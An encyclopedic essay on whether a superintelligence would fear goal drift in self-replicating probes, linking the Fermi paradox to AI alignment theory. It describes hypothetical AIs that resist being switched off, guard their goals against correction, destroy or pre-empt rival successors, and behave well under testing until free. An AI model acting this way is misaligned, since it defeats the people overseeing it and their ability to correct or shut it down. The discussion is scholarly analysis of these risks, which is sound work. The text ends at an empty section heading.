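# The successor alignment problem facing an expanding superintelligence

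## Self-replicating probes and the problem of building a trustworthy successor

The successor alignment problem is the difficulty an artificial intelligence would face in getting the machines it builds to pursue its own goals. It is most severe for a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at nearly every cognitive task, including engineering and the design of other AIs. Suppose such a system wanted the matter and energy of other stars. Light takes years to reach even the nearest of them, so the system could not supervise work there and would have to send machines that act alone and build more of themselves. If those machines came to pursue different goals, it would have surrounded itself with competitors. The question of whether this risk would keep a superintelligence from expanding draws on astronomy and on later work in AI safety.

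### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Galaxy has had ample room and time for technological civilizations to arise and spread, yet nobody has found a trace of one. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. The name is probably a misnomer. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) uses the recollections of people at the table to argue that Fermi was doubting whether interstellar travel is feasible, not whether aliens exist. The phrase seems to have first appeared in print in 1977, two years after the astronomer Michael Hart published the argument that most people now mean by it.

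Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He argued that other intelligent beings in the Galaxy would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized it, as humans colonized the Earth, so their absence means they do not exist. He also considered explanations based on choice. The inhabitants of some planet of Vega might have preferred contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, but they must have kept that preference ever since, and so must every other species in the Galaxy. A superintelligence's caution about its own machines is also an explanation based on choice. To account for the silence, it is not enough to show that caution would be sensible, because practically every builder must have been cautious at every time.

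In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that the apparent absence of other civilizations bears on humanity's own prospects. He listed the steps by which dead matter could become a civilization that visibly spreads through space: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the present human stage, and an explosion of colonization. As far as anyone can tell, nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed them all, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. The Great Filter is whatever step or steps make the full sequence so rare. Hanson expected the spread to be visible because colonists would rearrange what they found, for instance by putting so many solar collectors around a star that its light changed.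 If the filter lies behind humanity, perhaps at the first cells, then humans have already been lucky, but if it lies ahead, something is likely to stop them from colonizing space.

### How a probe copies itself, and who pays

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that travels to a star, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines well before anyone sketched such a spacecraft. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes one of his models, in which the machine is a box of 80 by 400 squares on a grid, with a tail of coded instructions 150,000 squares long. The box follows the instructions to organize the inert squares around it into a second box, then copies its own tail and attaches the copy. The offspring follows the same instructions and passes them on. A probe's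 goals would presumably be copied in the same way, as part of the instructions or of the mind they describe, so a fault in the goals could reach every later generation.

Freitas also made an early attempt at the engineering. His probe is an enlarged version of Daedalus, a fusion-powered starship that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed to fly past Barnard's Star. It weighs about 10.7 million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fuel, and reaches Barnard's Star in roughly fifty years at about 12 percent of the speed of light. There it slows down and drops a 443-tonne "seed" onto a moon of a giant planet. The seed takes 500 years to build a factory, which then produces a new probe every 500 years, with fuel mined from the planet's atmosphere. Freitas presented the design as a plausibility argument, not a blueprint. Proposed designs have since become lighter. Ellery (2022),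 in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, envisages 3D printing from asteroid material and thinks a probe could copy itself in a few years at most.

The appeal of all this is the price. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, compared a self-replicating probe that costs *Q* with an ordinary probe that costs *q* and visits one star. Exploring *N* stars costs *Nq* with ordinary probes. With replicating ones it costs *Q*, however large *N* becomes, because the sender pays for only one machine. Replication is therefore cheaper as soon as

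*N* > *Q*/*q*.

They estimate that a replicating probe costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, so it is cheaper for exploring more than the nearest 100 to 1,000 stars. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a replicating probe that costs 100 times as much as an ordinary probe works out to a billionth of the price of an ordinary probe for each star explored. For programs shorter than about 10,000 years, however, ordinary probes send back more information because they do not stop for centuries to build factories.

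Frank Tipler, the physicist who did most to bring such machines into the debate, had made the same point about cost in 1980. In a passage that the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams reproduces, he wrote that the sender need only build enough probes to ensure that one copies itself, and that the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species". The saving extends beyond exploration because, as Ellery points out, a machine that can copy itself from raw rock can also build other things, which is what a superintelligence seeking resources would care about.

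### How long the Galaxy takes to fill

Hart supposed that ships carrying colonists travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and that each colony sent out further expeditions. Without pauses, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. Tipler replaced the colonists with self-replicating machines of about human intelligence and assumed the rockets of his own day. His estimate, which Gray quotes, was less than 300 million years. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) assumed a probe that needs 40,000 years to reach the nearest star and estimated 100 million years to cover the whole Galaxy, or a few million at a tenth of light speed.

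Ellery calculates that if each probe makes two offspring, there will be some 424 billion probes within 24 generations. The time needed to fill the Galaxy then depends on its width of 100,000 light-years, which takes about a million years to cross at a tenth of light speed. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a range of 50 million to one billion years for relatively slow starships. The estimates differ largely because they assume different speeds and stopovers, but the differences hardly matter for the paradox because the Galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Tipler's 300 million years is 3 percent of that age, and Hart's figure is less than a hundredth of one percent.

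The distance between galaxies also offers little protection from a single incautious builder. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, modelled self-spreading technology in an expanding universe, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If the technology spread at a tenth of light speed, roughly one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now.

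### The alignment problem with a superintelligence as the builder

Gray noticed that these timetables assume Tipler's machines would run for hundreds of millions of years and "follow orders without question or deviation or evolution", an assumption familiar to people who work on AI safety.

For humans, the alignment problem is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals in line by line, and they infer what it is aiming at from how it behaves. A system that behaves well under observation may behave differently once it has more freedom, and the more capable it is, the less its builders can rely on checking its work. But human developers have the system close at hand, and can hope to notice a fault and retrain the system or switch it off.

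A superintelligence deciding whether to build and launch probes is in a similar position to human AI developers. Here it is called the parent AI, and any agent it builds to act in its place is called a successor. Successor alignment is the task of making successors, and their successors in turn, pursue the parent AI's goals. The parent AI has a large advantage over human developers because it is a superb engineer and may be able to inspect its own workings and those of its successors in a way that nobody can yet inspect a large AI model. But distance makes it slow to detect and correct mistakes. A report from a probe 1,000 light-years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and an order to stop takes another 1,000 years to go back. In those 2,000 years, a working factory on Freitas's schedule produces four more probes. The parent AI therefore has to get its successors' goals right before launch,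 or else build in some means of correction that works without it.

A superintelligence that sends out self-replicating probes has to fear goal drift, a change in the goals that a line of agents pursues, whether through copying errors, learning or selection. At worst, drift produces a successor, or a descendant of one, whose goals conflict with the parent AI's and which can compete with it for resources. Tipler considered a version of this worry and replied that a species that fears losing control of its probes should fear its biological descendants just as much, because they will change too. That is a fair reply for a mortal species, but it has less force for a machine that can choose not to have descendants and might keep itself running, with its goals intact, for as long as it has energy.

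The difficulty of successor alignment depends on what the parent AI builds. An exact copy seems easiest, because it starts with the same goals, needs no new design, and can be checked by comparing two sets of data. But if the parent's goals refer to itself, the copy can become a competitor. An AI that wants to make many paperclips itself would compete with its copy to make them, whereas an AI that only wants many paperclips to exist could welcome the copy's help. The copy will also learn different things at a different star, and if this changes its goals, the parent will have created an AI that is as capable as itself but wants something else.

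A simpler machine gives the parent AI less to worry about in that respect, since the parent could understand it fully. Ellery proposes storing a probe's control system in read-only form, so that it cannot learn and, in his view, cannot depart from its instructions. But he also argues in the same paper that a probe needs a high degree of autonomy, including learning or some capacity to evolve, to cope with unfamiliar star systems. Both may be achievable in one machine, but they conflict, because a builder who limits a probe's learning has to foresee more of what it will encounter.

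A parent AI would find it hardest to vouch for a successor more capable than itself, because it would have to predict the behavior of something that can out-think it. Humans face the same problem in aligning AI. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, sees high intelligence as a safeguard because a brilliant probe should easily recognize when one of its offspring is harmfully abnormal. That may be right, but it helps the parent AI only while the inspecting probe still has the original goals. A parent AI might also end up with more capable successors without choosing to. Ellery suggests that the sender could broadcast new designs to upgrade old probes, but a probe that can adopt an improved design may also be able to devise one itself.

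### Drift, expansion and the decision to launch

Arguments about runaway probes often conflate three questions: whether successors would drift, whether drift would stop the expansion, and whether fear of drift would stop the parent AI from launching probes at all. Answering one does not answer the others.

Whether successors would drift depends on engineering and on how minds change as they learn. Ellery thinks that error-correcting codes can keep a design fixed for the two dozen generations it takes to fill the Galaxy. This addresses accidental copying errors, which much of the literature calls mutation, but not how a probe's goals might change through its own reasoning.

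Even if successors do drift, the expansion need not stop. Probes whose goal has changed from making paperclips to only making more probes would still fill the Galaxy, possibly sooner than their designer planned. Drift would halt the spread only if the altered probes broke down, attacked the others or no longer sought to travel. Wiley separates this issue from the question of whether a civilization would launch probes at all. He discusses under "inefficacy" the proposal that mutant probes would prey on the rest and slow them down, and under "voluntary refrainment" Carl Sagan and William Newman's 1983 argument that a wise civilization would never build such machines because they might one day destroy it.

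The decision to launch depends on what the parent AI believes beforehand and on what it stands to gain or lose. It might stay at home because it fears drift that would never have happened. It might also launch fully expecting drift, if the gains came early enough or if the alternative was to leave the stars to someone else. Ellery holds that the usefulness of self-replication outweighs the kind of fear Sagan and Newman described, and his reasons to go include reconnaissance, the advantage of moving first and insurance against disaster at home. Those benefits are real, but listing them is not enough to decide whether a builder that might lose everything to a rival should launch.

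People who doubt that misaligned AI could be the Great Filter often object that such an AI would itself spread visibly. This objection would be weaker if a superintelligence were reluctant to launch probes.

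## The argument that a superintelligence would fear its own successors

The theory that predicts a superintelligence would expand also implies that it would have reason to fear doing so. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so one can expect an AI to seek them whatever it ultimately wants. These include matter and energy, which it would send probes to collect. They also include its own survival and the permanence of its goals, which the probes might threaten, depending on what they become. An AI "fears" an outcome, in the sense used here, if it plans to avoid it, whether or not it feels anything.

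### Guarding goals and staying in existence

The idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his presentation of that paper, he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. This tendency of an agent to keep itself running, normally as a means to its goals, is called self-preservation.

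The robot also has a reason to protect the goal itself. If someone altered the robot to value checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its present standards. Changes that the robot makes to itself carry the same risk. Their effects last, whether they improve its algorithms or subtly shift its goal, so Omohundro expected AIs to study themselves in detail before altering anything. He imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion.

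The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. The argument covers only final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, because any intelligent agent will revise its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal to make its promises credible, to please or frustrate others who care what it wants, or because it wants to become a different kind of agent. It might also delete part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds duress as an exception, since a defeated agent would rather have its goals partly rewritten than be destroyed.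 Most of these exceptions barely apply to a superintelligence that is alone at its star, because it has nobody to bargain with and plenty of memory.

A successor whose goals have drifted would have the same tendencies. It would protect its changed goals and resist its maker's attempts to restore the old ones. The parent AI could have repaired the fault before launch, but trying to repair it afterwards may lead to conflict.

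Both writers nevertheless expected expansion. Omohundro argued that most resources are in space and that whoever reaches a region first can keep others out of it. Copies in many places also protect against the loss of any one of them. Bostrom predicted a sphere of probes growing at some fraction of the speed of light, which would take only the resources needed for a single successful probe. Even an AI that only cared about its home planet could use the extra resources to defend it. But a probe is only successful in this sense if its descendants stay loyal, and Bostrom's estimate leaves out the effort of making sure that they do. In a footnote he does grant that a superintelligence without rivals might avoid technologies that could threaten its internal stability, much as a world government might decline to develop tools that would help rebels. Probes of doubtful loyalty could threaten a superintelligence's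 stability in this way.

### When survival and goals pull apart

An agent that never builds another can usually protect both its survival and its present goals (goal-content integrity) with the same actions. The two aims can conflict once the agent is able to make a successor. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival for software that can duplicate itself and switch bodies. He suggests that humans tend to put survival first because it is usually one of their final goals.

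Whether an AI should accept its own destruction depends on whether its goal mentions itself. An impersonal goal, such as "let there be many paperclips", is satisfied equally well no matter who achieves it. An AI with this goal should let a successor destroy it if the successor shares the goal and would achieve more. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker may conclude that it should destroy itself to let the stronger control the universe. An AI with a self-referential goal, such as "let me make many paperclips", gains nothing from being replaced, however many paperclips its replacement makes.

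An AI with an impersonal goal still has some reason to stay in existence because, as Omohundro pointed out, it will usually be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Suppose a successor would make ten times as many paperclips as its maker if it is loyal, and none if it is not. The maker should then step aside if it is more than 10 percent confident that the successor is loyal. If a loyal successor would make only 1 percent more paperclips, the maker needs to be about 99 percent confident before stepping aside.

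If an AI's goal refers to the AI itself, even a perfect copy becomes a competitor. The parent AI could avoid this by building a successor with the goal "let the parent make many paperclips". Such a successor would send material home instead of competing for it. But the parent would then have to write a new goal into its successor, which is harder than copying its own mind.

### The argument for caution

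The case for staying at home runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence has final goals that extend far into the future, and it plans to achieve them.
2. It therefore has a reason to avoid creating rivals, which could take resources it needs or destroy it.
3. To use the resources of other stars, it would have to build successors that act beyond its reach and build successors of their own.
4. It could not be confident enough that all of them would keep its goals.
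5. Those that did not could become strong enough to threaten what it already has.
6. By the standard of its own goals, this danger outweighs what the other stars would bring.
7. It would therefore not launch self-replicating probes.

The claims about goals and rivals come from Omohundro and Bostrom, and successors must be independent because of the distances involved. Neither writer's account of the drives establishes whether the danger outweighs the gain, which depends on the probabilities and on what the parent could lose. The claim about confidence is the successor alignment problem. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has defended a closely related claim at length.

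### Salib's argument about self-improvement

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) is about AIs on Earth that could make themselves more capable. The usual argument that AI threatens humans has three parts: a highly capable agent can have almost any goal, agents with very different goals will tend to seek survival and resources, and alignment is hard. Salib noticed that none of this depends on the builder being human, so if the argument gives people a reason to fear a more capable AI, it gives an AI the same reason. The economist Joshua Gans had already studied whether AIs would want to improve themselves, using a formal economic model whose stronger assumptions Salib tried to avoid.

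He begins with a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful AI and gives it a different goal, collecting steel. The steel AI starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. When the maker tries to disable it, the steel AI destroys the maker, because it could not collect steel if it were switched off.

The maker might instead give the successor its own training objective, the formula that scores an AI's behavior during training. Here an AI may have a large advantage over human developers, because it may be able to copy its objective exactly, whereas nobody can write down everything that humans value. But even an exact copy can create a rival. Suppose the formula gives an AI credit only for paperclips that it makes itself. The copied formula will then reward the successor only for the successor's paperclips, and the successor can make more of them by eliminating its maker and taking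 the steel.

To avoid this, the two AIs could share a single objective and the same hardware, so that whatever raises one's score raises the other's. Alternatively, the maker could retrain itself and become the successor. Salib argues that neither method is safe, because of goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns to pursue a goal that accompanied the rewarded one during training but is distinct from it. His main example is humans. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, but those ancestors came to want food and sex, and people who understand evolution still do not put the number of their descendants first.

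Salib also cites an experiment in which an AI received a reward for opening chests in a virtual environment, and needed a key for each chest. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the experimenters put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

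Now suppose that the paperclip AI learned to make paperclips by bending metal, and came to value bending for its own sake. It trains a successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, receives large rewards for it, and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips than its maker did, so it is an improvement by the standard of the objective. But the maker cares about bending rather than paperclips as such, and sees the successor using up metal on something the maker does not want. The maker now has a reason to stop the successor, and the successor has a reason to strike first.

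Salib expects that highly capable systems produced by training will normally learn a goal that goes along with the rewarded one, rather than the rewarded goal itself. There are many such goals, so a system will probably come across one of them first, and may find it easier to build on that goal than to start again. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. It is much easier for a person to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food than by thinking about the number of their distant descendants. Developers also discard systems that visibly tamper with their own scores, which makes it less likely that a system will aim at the score directly. An AI building a successor could avoid these problems by reading its own learned goals and writing them into the successor. But in present AI systems these goals are spread over billions of numerical settings that nobody can fully interpret,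 so an AI built in the same way would face one of the main obstacles that human developers face.

Making exact copies would avoid the hazards of training, but Salib gives two reasons they could still pose risks. Large groups of agents often behave in ways that their members do not want, as corporations and governments do. He also thinks that learned goals will usually be self-referential, because training has to reward an AI for what it does. Rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little.

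That last inference is doubtful. During training, an AI that wants paperclips to exist and an AI that wants to make them itself may behave the same way and receive the same rewards, so training does not settle which goal the AI will learn. Salib's own account of misgeneralization is a reason not to assume the learned goal will have the same form as the formula.

### The order in which abilities appear

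An AI will hold back from improving itself only if it can see the danger and cannot yet remove it. Salib therefore distinguishes three abilities, which can appear in six orders: improving itself, recognizing the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor.

| First ability | Second ability | Third ability | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Risk recognition | Alignment | Improves itself at first, then pauses until it can align successors |
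| Self-improvement | Alignment | Risk recognition | Improves itself without pausing |
| Risk recognition | Self-improvement | Alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment |
| Risk recognition | Alignment | Self-improvement | Waits until it can do both |
| Alignment | Risk recognition | Self-improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can |
| Alignment | Self-improvement | Risk recognition | Improves itself as soon as it can |

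Salib argues that an AI will most likely be able to recognize the risk first, improve itself second, and solve alignment last, because solving the harder problems requires solving the easier ones. To recognize the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable agent could have conflicting ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that understanding plus advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Human abilities fit this order, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a small number can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

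He predicted that AI progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AIs had any say in it. AI models now do a growing share of the research at leading developers. But humans direct that work, so it is only weak evidence about what the models would choose.

People who recognize the danger of advanced AI often build it anyway, because they expect competitors to do so if they stop. Salib thinks AIs could escape such races more easily. They might be able to inspect each other's code, an exact copy could infer what its counterpart would do, and only a few AIs might have to agree. This would be of limited help to a parent AI deciding whether to launch probes, because it can agree with other AIs in its own system but not with builders it has not discovered around distant stars. If it thinks such builders may already be expanding, it has a reason to hurry.

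### How much carries over to probes

Salib's argument is about AIs of roughly human ability, and it is awkward to apply to a superintelligence because his ranking has alignment arriving eventually, though last. He expects that if humans push AI well beyond their own level, the resulting systems will probably solve alignment before humans do, and then build even more capable successors that share their goals. A superintelligence that had improved itself cautiously would already have solved some version of the problem. One that humans had built directly might not have, but it would be much better equipped than they were to work on it. In either case, Salib's reasoning suggests that the superintelligence would pause and then expand.

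Probes may also be easier to align than the successors he has in mind. Most of his difficulties arise because the AI trains something more capable than itself, and errors in a system's goals arise during training. To mine asteroids, a parent AI could send a copy of itself or something much simpler.

An AI that improves itself at home can test each change and may have only one successor to worry about, but an AI that launches self-replicating probes has to trust generations that it will never inspect. An alignment method that failed in only one probe in a million would be very reliable by human standards, yet it would leave about 424,000 faulty probes among the 424 billion that Ellery's calculation puts in the Galaxy. It is unclear whether so small a minority could threaten a parent surrounded by aligned machines.

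The parent AI is also under less pressure to take the risk. If a human-level AI refuses to improve itself, people are likely to stop running it once they have a better model. A superintelligence that controls its own star system doesn't face that threat unless someone arrives from elsewhere. It already has a great deal to lose, so in this respect the case for caution is stronger for probes than for self-improvement.

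### Replies to the argument

People have often raised the same puzzle on internet forums about AI risk. If alignment is hard for reasons that aren't specific to human intelligence, then a future AI ought to find those reasons convincing too, and refuse to improve itself. Some have concluded that a misaligned AI could not rapidly make itself superintelligent without first solving alignment, though other participants were mostly unpersuaded.

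A common reply is that an AI already contains its own values. Human developers have to work out what they want and instill it in an unfamiliar kind of mind, whereas an AI can leave its values alone and improve other things, such as its processors, its knowledge of the world or its specialized tools. But an AI that does not know which parts of itself encode its values cannot be sure of leaving them alone. Salib adds that even running the same mind much faster might give it new priorities. The reply is more convincing for probes, because an AI that copies its whole mind does not need to know where its values are. However, what the copy learns after it departs could still change its values.

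Another suggestion is that an AI could use temporary copies, deleting them after each task and never letting them copy themselves. This might work for research in a data center, but self-replicating probes are useful because they make copies of copies. A parent AI could send only probes that do not replicate, but it would then lose the enormous saving that made expansion attractive.

Critics also point out that agents accept some risk. An AI that insisted on certainty would never do anything. An AI might decide that it has no chance of achieving its goals as it is, and that an imperfect successor would give it some chance. Living things reproduce despite the risk of mutation, and people sometimes choose experiences that will change what they value. Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. But most people would presumably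 refuse a brain implant that made them cleverer and stopped them caring about their families. Bostrom also suggests that humans tolerate changes in their goals partly because they do not know precisely what those goals are, and a superintelligence may know its own much better. Even so, the critics are right that the possibility of drift alone is not enough reason to avoid expanding.

The strongest objection to this argument as an explanation of the Fermi paradox is that the obstacle may only delay expansion. Each increase in ability may help an AI align the next generation, so that it pauses between advances instead of stopping. Even slow probes would fill the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age, so a million years spent on successor alignment before the first launch would make little difference. The problem could explain the silence only if it were so hard that practically no superintelligence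 ever became confident enough to launch.

Some AIs could also have goals that make them indifferent to the danger. For example, one that wanted as much intelligence as possible to exist might be willing to build successors that would destroy the AI that built them, as long as they went on creating intelligence. The expansion would begin if even one such AI launched self-replicating probes.

### The dispute over instrumental convergence

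The whole argument relies on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that its defenders conflate separate claims. Even if some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, it does not follow that most intelligent agents would pursue them, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

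Thorstad accepts that goals misgeneralize to some degree, but thinks the range of errors narrows as AIs become more capable and train in more varied environments. The AI that hoarded keys was a very simple system. When he asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it explained why that would be a mistake. This is good evidence that the model understood the intended goal. It is weaker evidence that the model would pursue that goal, since people can understand natural selection without wanting as many descendants as possible.

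Thorstad also examines a 2021 attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues to prove that AIs will tend to seek power. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They proved that if one shuffles the rewards among the states, the agent does better by keeping more options open in at least half of the possible shuffles. An agent that has been switched off stays in a single state forever, so most ways of assigning the rewards give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

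Thorstad objects that "power" in this theorem only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking control of the world. He then imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to enter it. Either designers could use this trick to make AIs safe, or a sensible AI would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off. In the second case, the number of available states was never a good guide to the AI's behavior.

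Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values does not show which values it was likely to have. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those two outcomes would make him prefer robbery, but that does not mean he could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, the values an AI learns from reasonably good training are not a random draw from all possible values.

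If Thorstad is right, a superintelligence has less reason to expand and less reason to fear its successors. A superintelligence with many concerns might not put gaining the resources of other stars above everything else, and its successors might not put taking their maker's resources above everything else. The reason for fear seems to weaken more, however, because sending probes to lifeless stars need not harm anyone, so a moderate interest in more resources could be enough to justify it. A successor would have to want resources badly enough to take them from its maker by force, and Thorstad's main objection is that nobody has shown that AIs are likely to go to such extremes.

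Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* points in the opposite direction. It uses decision theory to examine how an agent would tend to behave if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow found a bias toward preserving those desires, as Bostrom had expected, and toward choices that leave less to chance, but no similar bias toward acquiring resources. Such an agent would have a general reason to protect its goals, and perhaps to distrust machines it could not supervise, but no equally general reason to send those machines anywhere. These are only tendencies across random desires, though, and a superintelligence that already wants the resources of other stars has a motive to expand regardless.

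## The argument that aligning copies would be cheap

The case for caution depends on the claim that a superintelligence could not be confident that its probes would keep its goals. Many people who accept the rest of the argument reject that claim. A superintelligence would seem to have advantages over human developers, who find alignment hard. It could copy itself instead of training a new mind, inspect its own workings, rehearse the mission in simulation, and reuse the same solution at every star.

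People who call successor alignment cheap may mean that copying a mind is much easier than training one. This would hold even if nobody could ever solve alignment, because an AI could reproduce its own goals without understanding them, just as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. They may instead mean that a superintelligence would be clever enough to align its successors. That may be true, but it assumes that alignment has a solution that a clever enough mind could find, which the case for caution questions. A cleverer maker also faces a harder task if its successors have to be as clever as it is.

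*Successor alignment*, a short AI Alignment Forum entry by elifland and niplav, defines the problem as one that arises when an AI builds successors more capable than itself. An AI that sent out only exact copies would avoid the problem in that narrow sense, but it would still have to consider whether the copies would do what it wanted.

### Copying a mind instead of training one

Developers train large AI models by gradient descent. They measure how far a model's output falls short of what they want, adjust its billions of numerical settings, called weights, to reduce the shortfall, and repeat this a huge number of times. The model may end up with goals they didn't intend.

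Once an AI has been trained, its weights are a file that can be copied without further training. A second computer running the same file on the same inputs will behave the same way, apart from any randomness in how it runs. The parent AI can check the copy by computing a short fingerprint of each file instead of comparing them digit by digit. If even one digit differs, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ too.

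This advantage is real, and it does not depend on cleverness. But a superintelligence might need a computer the size of a city, and Freitas's probe delivers a seed of only 443 tonnes. The seed could carry the parent's mind as inert data until a factory at the destination had built a large enough computer. Until then, a smaller system would have to choose a landing site and run the factory. If that system is a reduced version of the parent, the parent will probably have to make it by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), which would bring back the hazards of training. An ordinary control program would avoid those hazards, but it could do less.

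A copy also inherits flaws that the parent has never discovered. A parent that has spent its whole existence in one solar system may not know how it would behave a thousand light-years from anything that could stop it, a situation that all of its copies will face.

Even an exact copy of an AI with a self-referential goal would compete with the original. Such an AI would therefore have good reason to stay where it is, even if copying itself required no resources.

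How often this conflict would arise depends on what an AI counts as itself. A program that has always run as thousands of copies, which its developers start and stop all day, might take "me" to mean all of them. It would then count a copy at another star as part of itself. But an AI that cares only about its own running process can't remove the conflict by copying itself more carefully.

### Inspecting its own mind

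A superintelligence might be able to examine all its own weights, but human developers can already do this with their models and still can't fully interpret them. Access alone therefore gives it no advantage over them, just as a perfect scan of your brain would not teach you neuroscience. A superintelligence would be better at interpreting what it found and could put millions of copies to work on the problem, but both points rely on the claim that it is clever enough to solve it.

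A parent AI does have another kind of advantage, because it can use its values without putting them into words. Human developers who want a model to be fair have to find examples, raters or written rules that capture fairness, and any of these can be wrong. A parent AI can look at a successor's decision and see whether it approves. This is a good way to catch errors, but only in the decisions the parent looks at. In Salib's example, the maker cares about bending metal and its successor comes to care about casting it. The successor could pass every check in which bending was the only method available.

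An agent that can't read its own goals can copy them, but it has no reliable way to transfer them to a different design. To build a new kind of mind, it must either find its goals and express them in terms the new design can use, which requires the understanding it lacks, or train the new mind to imitate its choices, which means relying on training again.

A parent AI that can only make exact copies of itself is seriously limited when it builds probes. It might want, for example, a mind small enough to fit on board, or one that can withstand radiation and run for centuries on little power. It would have to give up these designs, along with any improvement that requires redesigning the mind. It would also be vulnerable to any builder elsewhere that had solved the alignment problem and could keep improving its machines.

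### Rehearsing the mission

Before launch, the parent could run a copy through simulated missions. In one, the copy might arrive at a star, find less metal than it expected, lose contact with home and start to build offspring. The parent could run thousands of years of mission time at high speed, restart the copy from any moment, and change one detail at a time. This might take a lot of computing, but the resources used would be small compared with the value of a galaxy.

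If a probe passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one of Ellery's 424 billion probes would fail on average, the parent would need about 1.3 trillion test missions without a failure. A superintelligence with the energy of a star might be able to run that many, especially if it tested the important decisions instead of entire voyages.

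However, the formula only covers situations like the ones in the tests, and the parent can only simulate surprises it can think of. The failures of identical copies would also be correlated. If some unforeseen situation turns one copy against its maker, it is likely to do the same to every copy that meets it. The parent would then face many faulty probes at once instead of the occasional defect expected from the statistics.

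A successor may also realize that it is being tested and behave well until it is free. A copy with an impersonal goal has no reason to do this, because it wants what the tester wants. But a copy with a self-referential goal has one if it expects a star of its own, and it knows what the tester is looking for because it has the same mind. Simpler machines are easier to test, since a control program with a few thousand rules can't detect that it is being tested.

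### Solving the problem once

A parent AI could spread the cost of solving alignment over every star it reaches. In Valdes and Freitas's comparison, a replicating probe that costs *Q* is cheaper than ordinary probes that cost *q* each once the number of stars *N* exceeds *Q*/*q*. If solving successor alignment adds a single cost *A*, the condition becomes

*N* > (*Q* + *A*)/*q*.

Suppose a replicating probe takes 100 times the resources of an ordinary one, and solving alignment takes a million times the resources of a replicating probe. Replication still takes fewer resources overall after about 100 million stars, which is a thousandth of the Galaxy. So successor alignment could be very hard and still require few resources per star. But the parent would probably worry more about a risk the formula leaves out, which is that an alignment method could seem to work when it doesn't. Reusing that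 method would spread the same defect everywhere.

Reuse also requires the design to stay the same, or the solution to work for new designs. People who discuss AI risk online disagree about how likely a solution is to work for new designs. Some think an AI would have to work out the theory of alignment only once, after which it would have its goals in a clear form and later upgrades would be almost trivial. Others expect the problem to get harder as the minds involved become more capable. They think a superintelligence could probably align a human-level mind in minutes, but might need new ideas each time it aligned another superintelligence. This disagreement doesn't matter to a parent that sends out one fixed design, because it never has to align a second design.

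### Probes that cannot change

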